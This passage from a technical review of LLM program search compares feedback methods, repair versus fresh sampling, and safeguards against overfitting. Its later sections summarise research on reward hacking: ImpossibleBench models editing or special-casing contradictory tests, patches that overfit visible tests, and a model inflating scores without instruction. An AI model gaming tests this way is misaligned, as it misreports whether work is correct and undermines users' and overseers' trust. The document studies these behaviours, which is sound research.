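| GRPO | Weights | 43.3 | 35.9 | 38.7 | 86.7 | 51.1 |
| MIPROv2 | Prompts | 55.3 | 36.2 | 47.3 | 81.6 | 55.1 |
| GEPA | Prompts | 62.3 | 38.6 | 52.3 | 91.9 | 61.3 |
| Feedback Descent | Prompts | 60.0 | 38.8 | 60.0 | 90.9 | 62.4 |

GEPA leads GRPO by about ten points, but the two methods differ in more than their feedback. GEPA edits the prompt, so it can add a complete instruction in one step, such as a reminder to look up a second document, while GRPO has to produce the same behaviour through many small changes to the weights. GEPA might therefore have beaten GRPO even if its reflecting model had seen only scores.

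Like GEPA, MIPROv2 changes prompts, but it chooses instructions and worked examples by Bayesian optimisation, a statistical method guided by scores. It beat GRPO by four points on average, so changing prompts seems to have been an advantage on these tasks even without GEPA's reflection. GEPA's six-point lead over MIPROv2 could come from reflection, Pareto selection or other differences between the systems.

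Pareto selection is probably not the main source of GEPA's lead over GRPO, though the evidence is indirect. Feedback Descent uses written feedback but keeps only one best candidate, and its average is about the same as GEPA's. The two averages were also close with GPT-4.1 mini, at 66.6 and 67.0. A direct test would keep GEPA's selection unchanged but replace its reflection material with scores.

### Comparing the ablations

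Small differences in any of these experiments may also depend on the search system around the feedback. Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel (2026), in *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery*, built 12 simple search systems by combining four ways of asking for a new candidate with three ways of choosing parents. They tested these systems on five tasks, and the best one depended on the task and the model. Three well-known systems, including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, did not consistently beat the simple ones.

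Sakarvadia and colleagues also found that the median score of a search's first 15 candidates correlated with the best score it eventually reached. A lucky start can therefore make one arm of an ablation look better when there are only a few runs. Giving the three well-known systems a better first candidate, within the same total budget, raised their final scores by 2 to 21%. Removing written feedback or edit records lowered the average by about 4% in JET, 5% in the reranking search, 7% in DIO-Agent and 9% in MADE. These drops are no larger than some of the gains that came from a better first candidate with the feedback unchanged.

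The table lists the comparisons in order, from the one that best isolates the effect of feedback content to the most confounded. The tasks use different scales, so effect sizes cannot be compared between them.

| Study | Task | What was removed | What stayed fixed | Effect of removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback Descent (Lee and colleagues) | Designing molecules | The match between explanations and molecules | The loop and the kind of text | 9.908 to 7.805 |
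| Feedback Descent (Lee and colleagues) | Designing molecules | All feedback except better or worse | The loop | 9.908 to 8.168 |
| JET (Teng and colleagues) | Programs for a shopping agent | The judge's diagnoses | The judge's scores and the proposer | 0.6869 to 0.6608, within the noise |
| MADE (Zhao and colleagues) | Code that draws charts | The judge's suggestions | The loop and the scores | 59.85 to 54.30, variation not reported |
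| DIO-Agent (Dong and colleagues) | Programs from input-output pairs | Failure cases, and possibly penalties in the score | Curriculum, simplicity ordering and probably the visible examples | 58.63 to 54.61, variation not reported |
| Component-aware feedback (Lin and colleagues) | Document rerankers | Edit records | Separate measures and search control | 0.403 to 0.382, mixed across datasets |
| Component-aware feedback (Lin and colleagues) | Document rerankers | Edit records and separate measures | Search control | 0.403 to 0.358 |
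| GEPA and GRPO (reproduced by Lee and colleagues) | Four language tasks | Not an ablation: weight training replaces reflection, prompt edits and Pareto selection | The starting model and the tasks | 61.3 against 51.1 |

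## When a fresh attempt beats a repair

An ablation measures whether failure cases improve the repair of a failed program, but it doesn't compare repair with using the same budget to write new programs without feedback. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026), which studies small code models, calls fresh samples at an equal budget the true competitor of feedback-assisted repair. A proposer that interprets its failure cases correctly can still do worse than one that starts again.

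### The break-even point

Suppose a fresh attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, while a repair succeeds with probability r and costs c times as much. A budget that pays for B fresh attempts then pays for B/c repairs. If the attempts are independent, the chance that every fresh attempt fails is (1 − p)^B, and the chance that every repair fails is (1 − r)^(B/c). Repair is the better use of the budget when

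1 − (1 − r)^(1/c) > p.

The table gives the success rate a repair needs to break even.

| Success rate of a fresh attempt | Repair costs the same | Repair costs twice as much | Repair costs four times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 10% | 19% |
| 20% | 20% | 36% | 59% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 94% |

A repair can have a low success rate and still beat a fresh attempt on tasks that the model rarely solves from scratch. When AlphaEvolve edits a file of several hundred lines, for example, the chance of writing a better file from scratch may be close to zero, so even an unreliable repair is worth trying.

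Several things affect c. A repair prompt contains the parent's code and a failure report, and the model may write a diagnosis before any code. But a short edit can use fewer tokens than a fresh program, because the model doesn't rewrite the unchanged lines. *Experimental Settings in LLM-Based Program Repair* (2026) adds tool calls, running time and money to what a comparison should report.

The repair success rate r depends on the parent. Program B needs one line moved, while Program C, the lookup table, has nothing worth keeping. Suppose p = 0.3 and c = 1.5, so that a repair has to succeed more than 41% of the time to beat a fresh attempt. If r is 0.6 for B and 0.1 for C, the search should repair B and discard C, although both score 5/8.

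Repeated repairs of one parent are also correlated, because they all depend on whether that parent can be repaired. Suppose half of all failed programs can be repaired, with a 60% chance of success per attempt, and the other half cannot. If the search makes ten attempts to repair one randomly chosen program, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 50%. If it makes one attempt on each of ten randomly chosen programs, the chance is about 97%, although it also has to write the ten programs.

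### Self-repair at equal budgets

In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) compared repair with resampling using GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Code Llama. The tasks came from HumanEval, a set of short Python functions, and APPS, a harder set of programming problems. When a program failed, the model received the code and an error message or a failed test, explained the fault and wrote a new version. The resampling baseline drew as many independent programs as the repair run produced in total.

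Whether repair beat fresh attempts depended on how the budget was divided. For GPT-4 on APPS, ten initial programs with one repair each had a pass rate 1.05 times that of 20 fresh programs. Two initial programs with ten repairs each had a pass rate 0.97 times that of 22 fresh programs. Having more initial programs makes it more likely that at least one is close to correct.

Olausson and colleagues found it hard to predict when repair would do better than a fresh attempt, because p and r tend to rise together. An easier task is easier both to repair and to solve from scratch. The largest gains from repair came on harder problems, and GPT-3.5 improved by up to 34% over resampling on competition-level tasks.

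Better explanations of the failures helped much more than extra repairs. When a stronger model wrote the explanations, repair beat resampling at every budget tested. In a small study, replacing GPT-4's explanations with human programmers' explanations raised the share of successful repairs from 33.3% to 52.6%. If a repair takes twice as much compute as a fresh attempt, that increase moves the break-even value of p from 18% to 31%, ignoring the programmers' time. GPT-4 already had the error messages, so much of its difficulty was in working out what they implied about the code.

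The experiment used the same tests for feedback and grading, so it measures how efficiently each method finds a program that passes known tests. It gives little evidence of how those programs handle other inputs.

### A placebo for failure feedback

*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) separated the effect of seeing a failed program from the effect of seeing why it failed. Three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open code model, attempted 378 short Python tasks and could retry each failed task up to eight times. One retry prompt contained only the original task. Another, the placebo, added the failed program and a notice that it was wrong. The other two also gave the failing input with the expected and actual outputs, and one of them asked the model to write a diagnosis before retrying.

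| Retry prompt | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retry | 56.6% | 59.8% | 70.9% |
| Task only (resampling) | 74.9% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Failed program and notice | 68.8% | 70.9% | 80.2% |
| Failed program and failure case | 68.8% | 73.5% | 81.0% |
| Failed program, failure case and diagnosis | 68.8% | 74.3% | 82.8% |

Failure cases appear to improve the smallest model's result by 12.2 percentage points over no retry, but they do 6.1 points worse than resampling. They also had no statistically significant advantage over the placebo at any model size, which is direct evidence against the second premise for these models. Verma notes that parallel work on even smaller models found an advantage over generic placebos, so the result may depend on the setup.

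Verma attributes the losses to anchoring, in which a model stays too close to the program in its prompt. When the prompt included the failed program, 33 to 68% of retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2 to 14% under resampling. Adding solved examples from other tasks had no measurable effect, so prompt length was probably not the cause.

Anchoring did less damage to models whose first attempts were better. Across six model configurations, the loss from the placebo prompt shrank from 13.8 points for a model that solved 20% of tasks on the first attempt to 1.9 points for one that solved 71%. The better model's failed programs were presumably closer to correct, and so were better starting points for repair.

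*How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) found a similar pattern on HumanEval. With five attempts, Llama 3.1 8B solved 79.9% of tasks by resampling and 76.8% by repair, while three stronger models did at least as well with repair. But the repair runs always took the model's most likely output, while the resampling runs used random sampling, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the feedback.

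Both experiments used models much weaker than the best available in late 2026. Verma cites work at frontier scale in which forbidding the model to run code reduced accuracy only slightly, so stronger models may not depend heavily on execution feedback either. All these tasks came with a description of what the program should do. A proposer that must infer the task from eight input-output pairs will usually have a lower p, which makes repair more attractive.

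### Choosing which program to repair

A search can choose between repair and resampling as it runs. REx, introduced by Tang, Hu and colleagues (2024) in *Code Repair with LLMs gives an Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoff*, makes this choice before every call to the model. It treats the choice as a bandit problem, in which a gambler must choose between slot machines with unknown payouts. Each program is a machine, and repairing it is a pull of the lever. Each failed repair produces another program, which adds a new machine.

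REx keeps an estimate of r for each program in the form of a Beta distribution, which describes an uncertain probability:

Beta(1 + Ch, 1 + C(1 − h) + N).

Here h is the share of tests the program passes, N is the number of times the model has failed to repair it, and C controls how much weight the score gets. The search runs as follows:

1. Start with an empty program. "Repairing" it means writing a fresh one.
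2. Draw a random number from each program's distribution and choose the program with the highest draw.
3. Ask the model to repair that program, with one randomly chosen failed test in the prompt.
4. Stop if the new program passes every test. Otherwise, add 1 to the parent's N, store the new program and return to step 2.

The mean of the distribution is (1 + Ch)/(2 + C + N). (The paper has 2C in the denominator, which doesn't match the distribution it gives.) With C = 20, Program A2, which scores 7/8, starts with a mean of 0.84, and Program B starts at 0.61. After nine failed repairs, A2's mean falls just below B's. REx draws at random, so it may well try B before then.

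The empty program has no score, so the mean of its distribution starts at 0.5 and falls to 1/(2 + N) after N unsuccessful fresh starts. REx therefore writes new programs mostly at the beginning, and does so again later when the stored programs score poorly or many attempts to repair them have failed.

Tang and colleagues tested REx on APPS, on visual puzzles from the ARC benchmark and on 38 loop-invariant problems. Compared with simpler rules for choosing what to repair, REx needed about half as many model calls on competition-level APPS problems, between a fifth and a half as many on loop invariants, and slightly fewer on ARC. It was no faster on introductory APPS problems. With a large budget, it solved only modestly more problems than the alternatives.

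The simpler rules also used repair, so these gains came from allocating repairs better. REx still relies on the score for its first estimate of r, so Programs B and C look equally promising until repairs of C start to fail. Tang and colleagues suggest that a richer method could take the problem and the repair history into account.

### Selection without repair

LLM-PV, the method in *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (Singhal, Mishra and colleagues, 2025), uses no repair. GPT-5 receives 100 labelled examples and writes up to five programs independently. The system runs each program on another 100 examples and keeps the most accurate one. Neither these validation examples nor the results go into a prompt.

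Each of the 13 main tasks requires a yes-or-no label, such as whether a 100-digit number is prime, whether a string of brackets is balanced, or whether ten hidden positions in a 100-bit string contain an odd number of ones (their parity). On 10,000 new inputs of length 100, the chosen programs were perfectly accurate on ten tasks. They scored 96.9% on a task about graphs and 80.6% on deciding whether a number plus 47 is prime. They did no better than guessing on the parity of a cryptographic hash, which is meant to look random.

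Selection can succeed like this when p is high. If each program has a 50% chance of being correct, at least one of five is correct 97% of the time. At 10%, that falls to 41%, and reaching 95% takes 29 programs. The extra candidates also need to differ from one another, which may be why writing ten patterns in one reply did not help in the regex experiment.

Singhal and colleagues did not test a version with failure feedback, so their results show only that most of these tasks did not need it between attempts. A reasoning model can also test and revise rules within a single attempt, and GPT-5 may have done so here. In a recorded example from ChatGPT, the model tried simple digit rules, found that they didn't fit the examples, moved on to remainders, and finally wrote a standard primality test.

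### DIO-Agent against 40 fresh attempts

By contrast, Dong and colleagues found that DIO-Agent's 40-round search outperformed the best of 40 independent programs, averaging 63.66% compared with 40.28%. The 63.66% figure matches the average of the three levels without images in a 40-round run, which explains why it differs from the headline result of 58.63%.

Failure feedback is one of many differences between the two methods. DIO-Agent also builds on earlier programs, reveals the examples in stages, prefers simple edits, penalises complexity and memorisation, and maintains several populations. In the ablation, the version without failure feedback averaged 60.4% on the three levels without images, compared with 64.6% for the full version. If the other method's 40.28% covers the same levels, DIO-Agent leads by about 20 points even without failure feedback.

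The baseline is uncertain. A single direct attempt averages 14.56% in this comparison but 39.1% on the same three levels in the paper's main results. If the higher figure is right, 39 extra attempts added only about one point, which would be surprisingly little. Dong and colleagues also matched the number of candidates rather than tokens, so the comparison leaves c unknown.

### Patches and repetition

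Repair can fail because the model patches a wrong approach instead of dropping it, for example by adding entries to Program C's table. DIO-Agent's runs show signs of this. Programs that grew more complex from stage to stage passed the held-out tests in 9 of 34 runs, while those that became steadily simpler passed in 17 of 18.

Hard tasks explain part of that difference. But in a larger set of runs, programs that grew still succeeded about 23 percentage points less often than the estimated difficulty of their tasks would predict. The growth may be a symptom rather than a cause, since a model that hasn't found the rule can only add special cases. *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures* (2026) cites Zheng and colleagues' related finding that repeated repair can do worse than resampling on contest problems, where the main difficulty is understanding the problem.

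A repair can also change too much. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) reports that most models rewrote code broadly when a small edit would have been enough, even when they had tests and error messages. Such a repair risks losing the parts that worked, and it comes close to a fresh attempt while still using the compute of a repair.

Long histories use more compute and may bring little benefit. Models can overlook details in the middle of a long prompt, so an early failure may have no effect on the next edit even though the search includes it every round.

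Repeated editing also tends to reduce variety. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, studied this without selection or task feedback. A model received a small program that controlled an agent on a grid and wrote a changed version, which became the next input. Each chain ran for 300 steps and accepted every valid program. The main experiment used Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite with 50 wordings of the instruction and three starting programs, giving 150 chains.

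The researchers counted distinct programs and also distinct "skeletons", which ignore details such as whether the agent turns left or right. In 87% of the chains, the model produced fewer than 20 distinct skeletons. The median was about ten, while a classical operator that replaced random parts of the program averaged 143. Many chains ended up alternating between a few programs.

The wording of the instruction had a large and unpredictable effect. Averaged over 30 chains each, "Generate a program with a small mutation applied" led to 1.7 skeletons and "Generate a program that includes exploratory modifications" led to 140. Models also differed widely. Claude Sonnet 4 produced a single skeleton in its most repetitive chain, and GPT-5 Mini with reasoning produced up to 225. The ranking of models is tentative because each had only four chains.

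Unlike in a real search, the model in these chains saw no failure cases and had no record of earlier programs, and either could have pushed it towards something new. Gurkan and colleagues also measured only the form of the programs, not their behaviour, and used one small language. Their experiment shows that a model's edits do not automatically produce variety, but it does not establish how much variety failure feedback would restore.

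### Keeping the search varied

To counter this loss of variety, some systems keep an archive of programs that behave differently, and others reject a new program if it is too similar to a stored one. Others use niching, which divides the search so that different kinds of program can develop separately. Gurkan and colleagues recommend testing an instruction on chains without selection before using it in a search, because similar wordings can produce very different amounts of variety.

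In Verma's experiment, asking the model to diagnose a failure before rewriting the program reduced nearly identical retries by about a third. But diagnosis used 2.5 to 5.5 times as many output tokens as resampling and never significantly outperformed it.

A designer can also keep the failure cases and leave out the failed program, as in the regex experiment's single-inference method. Leaving out the failed program helped Qwen3-8B in work by Hübotter and colleagues. This approach discards any working code in that program, so it suits short programs better than long ones.

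## Whether failure feedback reduces proxy optimisation

The experiments on repair give little evidence about whether failure feedback makes the final program more likely to do what the user wanted, and there are plausible arguments on both sides.

When the proposer sees only a score, any edit that raises the score counts as progress. A failure case can help it work out why the program is wrong. For example, if Program A returned [2, 4] for the input 8, the likely explanation is that the division has to repeat, and an edit based on that explanation also corrects 16 and 32. By making real improvements easier to find, failure feedback could lead the search to a general program before it finds a shortcut.

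The argument against failure feedback reducing proxy optimisation is that a failure case also contains the answer, so the proposer can copy it into the program. The system still selects programs by score, which is the same whether an answer is copied or computed. Repeating the division by 2 raises Program A's score to 7/8, but adding special cases for 8, 12 and 30 raises it to 8/8. Both arguments could be right, since the argument for is about the edits the proposer writes and the argument against is mostly about the programs the system keeps.

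### Overfitting and copying in DIO-Agent

Dong and colleagues analysed 115 DIO-Agent runs, one for each task without images. The final program passed every held-out test in 73 runs and failed at least one in the other 42. In 36 of those 42 runs, it had perfect accuracy on the visible examples. If the 73 successful programs did too, as the paper's definition of a solution requires, about a third of the programs with perfect accuracy on the visible examples (36 of 109) failed at least one held-out test.

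DIO-Agent used failure feedback in all these runs, so the feedback did not prevent overfitting. Once a program passes every visible example, there are no failures left to report, and only the rest of the system can push the search towards a more general program.

The 36 overfitted programs averaged 833.9 characters, compared with 249.8 for the successful ones. This fits the idea that the proposer patched individual cases, but the average hides large differences between types of task.

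| Type of task | Overfitted runs | Average length of overfitted programs |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 9 of 15 | 1,092 characters |
| Geometry | 7 of 18 | 247 characters |
| Bits and parity | 2 of 13 | 2,268 characters |
| Sequences | 1 of 18 | 743 characters |

The overfitted geometry programs were about as short as the successful programs overall. They probably contained a simple but wrong rule rather than a list of memorised answers, so a length penalty would not have caught them.

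Dong and colleagues also measured the share of the prompt's examples that each system copied into its programs, which was 14.0% for DIO-Agent and 27.3% for the AlphaEvolve baseline. Failure feedback may have contributed to this difference, but DIO-Agent also penalises overlap between the code and the examples, and its prompt forbids lookup tables and exact matching of inputs. Either measure could reduce copying by itself. The version without failure feedback would be a better comparison, but the paper does not report how much that version copied.

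### Changing access to the tests

A more direct approach is to vary what a model can see and count how often it takes shortcuts. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) did this in *ImpossibleBench*. They altered the tests to contradict each task's written description and told the models to follow the description, so a model could pass only by cheating.

In one task, a program must count the integers in a range that are divisible by k and have equally many odd and even digits. For the range 10 to 20 and k = 3, the correct answer is 2, because only 12 and 18 qualify, but the altered test lists 3 as the expected output. The failure case for a correct program would therefore show that it returned 2 instead of 3. A model that followed this feedback would have to break the correct program to pass the test.

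The larger of the two benchmarks contained 349 tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs in open-source Python projects. By default, the models could read and edit the tests. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to nearly zero, partly because a model is unlikely to match a wrong answer it hasn't seen, but it also lowered performance on the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only restored most legitimate performance and stopped models from editing them, though models could still write special cases for the tests.

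Zhong and colleagues also compared allowing the model a single submission with allowing several, with feedback on failed tests between attempts. Allowing several submissions raised the average pass rate on solvable tasks from 80% to 83% and cheating on impossible tasks from 33% to 38%. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the feedback's content from the effect of extra attempts, so it doesn't show that a score alone would have led to less cheating.

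Other changes had much larger effects, as the table shows. The second benchmark used short programming problems from LiveCodeBench.

| Change | Models and tasks | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several submissions with feedback | Average of all models, SWE-bench | 33% | 38% |
| Option to stop and ask for human help | GPT-5, SWE-bench | 54% | 9% |
| Option to stop and ask for human help | o3, SWE-bench | 49% | 12% |
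| Strict prompt instead of a loose one | GPT-5, LiveCodeBench | 92% | 1% |

The strict prompt included an instruction to stop and explain the problem if the tests contradicted the description. The option to stop helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less than the OpenAI models. Even so, a search that always requires another candidate may encourage shortcuts when the evaluator is wrong, whatever form the feedback takes.

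*Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (2025) comes closer to testing the content of feedback. The models first wrote patches, and automatically generated tests checked them. Of the 229 patches that passed, 50 (22%) failed the hidden tests. The models then revised the patches that had not passed, and could see the generated tests while doing so. This produced 22 more passing patches, of which 14 (64%) failed the hidden tests.

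Those 22 tasks were probably harder than average, since the first attempts had failed, so showing the tests may not have caused the higher failure rate. When the researchers gave the model only a pass/fail flag instead of the tests, fewer patches passed the generated tests, and slightly fewer passed the hidden tests. Overfitting remained common, so withholding the details removed some useful information without solving the problem.

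Long coding tasks show a similar pattern. Agents in the SpecBench experiments could inspect failed visible tests throughout the search, yet longer searches did not reliably reduce the gap between visible and held-out scores. Zhao and colleagues found that the gap often grew in later steps in the worst tenth of runs. They suggest that agents kept adding fixes for single features without improving the code those features share. The experiments had no score-only version for comparison, so this is evidence that detailed feedback is insufficient, but not that it makes the gap worse.

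### Better guidance towards an incomplete objective

Feedback can also make a search better at pursuing an objective that leaves something out. Lin and colleagues used feedback that recorded which edits changed which results. When the objective was ranking quality alone, the programs written with these records ranked documents better on average than AdaEvolve's, but used about a third more tokens per query (71,800 compared with 53,700).

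The edit records gave the proposer information about cost, but the objective did not penalise token use, so an edit that retrieved more documents at a higher cost counted as an improvement. Whether this is proxy optimisation depends on the user. The result was a better program for someone who cares only about quality, but someone who also pays for the tokens might have preferred a cheaper one.

Changing the objective reversed the result. Lin and colleagues combined quality and cost in the score

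s = 1 + min(a, b) + 0.05(a + b),

where a is the gain in quality over the seed program, as a share of the largest possible gain, and b is the share of the seed's tokens that the program saves. Both are limited to the range from −1 to 1. Suppose the seed's quality is 0.25. A program with a quality of 0.40 that uses twice as many tokens has a = 0.2 and b = −1, so it scores −0.04. One with a quality of 0.34 that uses half as many tokens has a = 0.12 and b = 0.5, and scores 1.15. The first wins on quality alone, and the second wins on the combined score.

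With this objective, the search with edit records found programs that used 12,676 tokens per query, compared with 14,243 for AdaEvolve, and had slightly higher average quality. The records helped the search under either objective but did not correct the choice of objective.

The evidence on overfitting is more mixed. In the three-dataset ablation, adding edit records to the separate measures reduced the drop between search and held-out queries from 0.066 to 0.051. Across all twelve datasets, however, the full system had a larger drop than AdaEvolve (0.054 versus 0.047).

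A transfer test was more favourable. Lin and colleagues took programs that the search had developed on biology questions and ran them unchanged on four other datasets. The programs written with edit records averaged 0.330, while AdaEvolve's averaged 0.271, barely above the seed's 0.266. Each method had only three programs and the results varied widely, but this is some evidence that the records led to more general improvements.

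### Bounding the gap by the information in the feedback

In adaptive data analysis, an analyst uses earlier results from a dataset to decide what to test next on the same data. Program search does this whenever results on the visible examples influence the next candidate. *VERSE* (2026) applies the idea to searches for agent programs. It credits 2015 work by Dwork and colleagues and by Blum and Hardt with bounds based on how many different values the feedback can take.

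The bound starts with a program that someone chose before seeing the examples. If there are n examples, the probability that its visible accuracy exceeds its true accuracy by more than t is at most exp(−2nt²). Now suppose the search receives B bits about the examples in total. There are 2ᴮ possible sequences of bits, and each leads to one final program once the search's random choices are fixed. The search is therefore choosing from at most 2ᴮ programs. Adding up their probabilities of a large error shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

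visible accuracy − true accuracy ≤ √((B ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)).

The table gives the bound for 1,000 examples, 20 rounds and δ = 0.05.

| What the search receives | Bits in total | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Only which of 20 programs scored best, at the end | 4.3 | 0.05 |
| Whether each program beat the best so far | 20 | 0.09 |
| Each program's full score | 199 | 0.27 |
| Each program's pass/fail vector | 20,000 | No useful bound |

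A single pass/fail vector raises the bound to 0.59. Three raise it above 1, which makes it uninformative because two accuracies cannot differ by more than 1. Failure cases can carry more bits still because they include outputs. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) develops a more general measure of how much an analyst has learned about a dataset, and shows that such guarantees still hold when each step depends on earlier results.

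The bound assumes that the examples are independent draws from the same population of inputs that defines true accuracy, which hand-picked examples are not. It also assumes that B includes everything the search learns about the examples, including through selection, because the choice of parent reveals something about the scores. Finally, it assumes that the examples cannot influence the proposer by any other route. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) notes that a pretrained model could violate this condition if its training data overlapped with the examples. DIO-Agent violates it by listing the examples in the prompt. The bound covers only overfitting, not evaluator exploits or omitted aims.

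The table gives an upper limit on overfitting rather than a prediction of it. Richer feedback leaves more room for overfitting, but a proposer could receive every pass/fail vector and still write a perfectly general program.

A small amount of feedback per round can also do harm if a search runs for long enough. Suppose the task is to answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and the search has access to the questions but not the answers. It starts with a table that has "yes" for every answer, which is right about half the time. Each round it changes one answer and keeps the change if the evaluator reports an improvement. After 1,000 rounds, the table is perfect on the visible questions but still right only half the time on new ones. This gap in accuracy of 0.5 is close to the bound of 0.59 for 1,000 bits. After 20 rounds, the gap would be about 0.01, far below the bound of 0.09.

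*Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) proves that if the available programs are varied enough, even a single bit indicating which of two candidates is better allows a search to inflate its score without real improvement. In the paper's experiments, a language model did this without being instructed to exploit the score, because promoting higher-scoring candidates was enough to produce the behaviour.

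### New counterexamples and repeated failures

The bound is consistent with the regular-expression experiment, where detailed counterexamples made the final patterns more likely to be exactly right, because the bound applies to a fixed set of examples and a checker that returns new counterexamples enlarges that set.

A proposer can still special-case each new counterexample, but this works poorly if the checker keeps finding more. Suppose a checker covers the numbers from 1 to 1,000 and returns one wrong answer per round. A table of the eight visible answers would need 992 more entries, and so 992 more rounds, to pass. A general factorisation program would pass at once. New counterexamples therefore change which programs succeed, while a better description of old failures can only change which successful programs the proposer is likely to find.

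If several programs fit the visible examples, a clear failure report could still make the one that generalises easier to find. Whether it does depends on the proposer, and none of the experiments here measures this effect separately from the other parts of a search.

Adding visible tests in SpecBench had mixed effects, even when the tests were about as difficult as the held-out ones. Zhao and colleagues conclude that additional tests help when an agent can write the right program but lacks a signal to do so, and help less when the program itself is too difficult.

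### Safeguards

The simplest safeguard is to split the examples into three sets. The proposer can see full failure cases from a feedback set, a separate selection set is used to choose which programs survive, and a third set is used only for the final test. The proposer can still special-case the feedback examples, but those edits will not help a program survive unless they also work on the selection set.

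Singhal and colleagues used a similar separation in LLM-PV and gave the model no feedback. For five programs and 100 validation examples, they guarantee with 95% confidence that the chosen program's error is at most about 35 percentage points above the target, provided the model writes enough candidates to include a good one. Their actual results were much better, which again shows that such bounds are cautious.

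A search that needs some signal from the selection set can work with very little. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, agents designed ways to train machine-learning models. They performed as well, or nearly as well, when they received one bit indicating whether they had improved instead of a numerical validation score. The agents overfitted when they had direct access to the validation data and a prompt that pushed them to exploit it. The advantage they gained disappeared when they had to describe their method briefly to another agent without that access.

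A system gets stronger protection if it scores each new program on 50 fresh examples instead of reusing the same 1,000 in all 20 rounds. The same reasoning then limits the gap to about 0.24 for all 20 programs at once, with 95% confidence. This is slightly better than reusing all 1,000 examples and reporting full scores. The system can also show the proposer every failure after each round, because later programs are scored on different examples. However, scores based on 50 examples are noisier, which makes selection less accurate.

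*Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2026) describes this kind of data splitting as suitable for searches with few rounds. For searches with many rounds, it points to methods that add random noise to each reported result to limit how much the search learns about any individual example. Noise would suit a score better than a failure case, because a deliberately wrong expected output would mislead the proposer.

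Replay has the narrower purpose of catching regressions. In a sample of 30 DIO-Agent tasks, the held-out pass rate fell on only one or two tasks in each of the three later stages. Replay may be part of the reason, although every stage also retained the earlier examples. Replay cannot detect that a program has memorised those examples, because a lookup table passes them every time.

Simplicity limits work differently, because they restrict the number of programs that a search can return. Singhal and colleagues give a standard bound for a program of length L that fits all m examples:

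error ≤ (L ln|Σ| + ln(2L²/δ)) / m,

where |Σ| is the number of different symbols the language allows. For 50 symbols chosen from 64, roughly the length of a correct factorisation program, 1,000 examples limit the error to about 22% with 95% confidence. The proof counts every program of that length, so the limit holds however much feedback the proposer received. With only eight examples, however, the bound exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing.

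A simple program can also be wrong, as the overfitted geometry programs show. *Evolutionary Search for Automated Design of Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (2026) describes a search whose prompt limited programs to three input features. The open model gpt-oss-120B followed the limit consistently, but programs from Claude generalised better. This suggests that a proposer's ability can matter more than how well it follows a simplicity rule. The models differ in many ways, so the comparison does not show that the limit was harmful.

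A program that fails a held-out test is wrong or too slow, but it has not necessarily taken a shortcut. On the clear problems that Gabor and colleagues studied, nine solutions passed the visible tests but failed a held-out one. Four of these were genuine attempts to solve the problem that missed an edge case or ran too slowly on a large input. Someone has to read the code to tell such failures from shortcuts.
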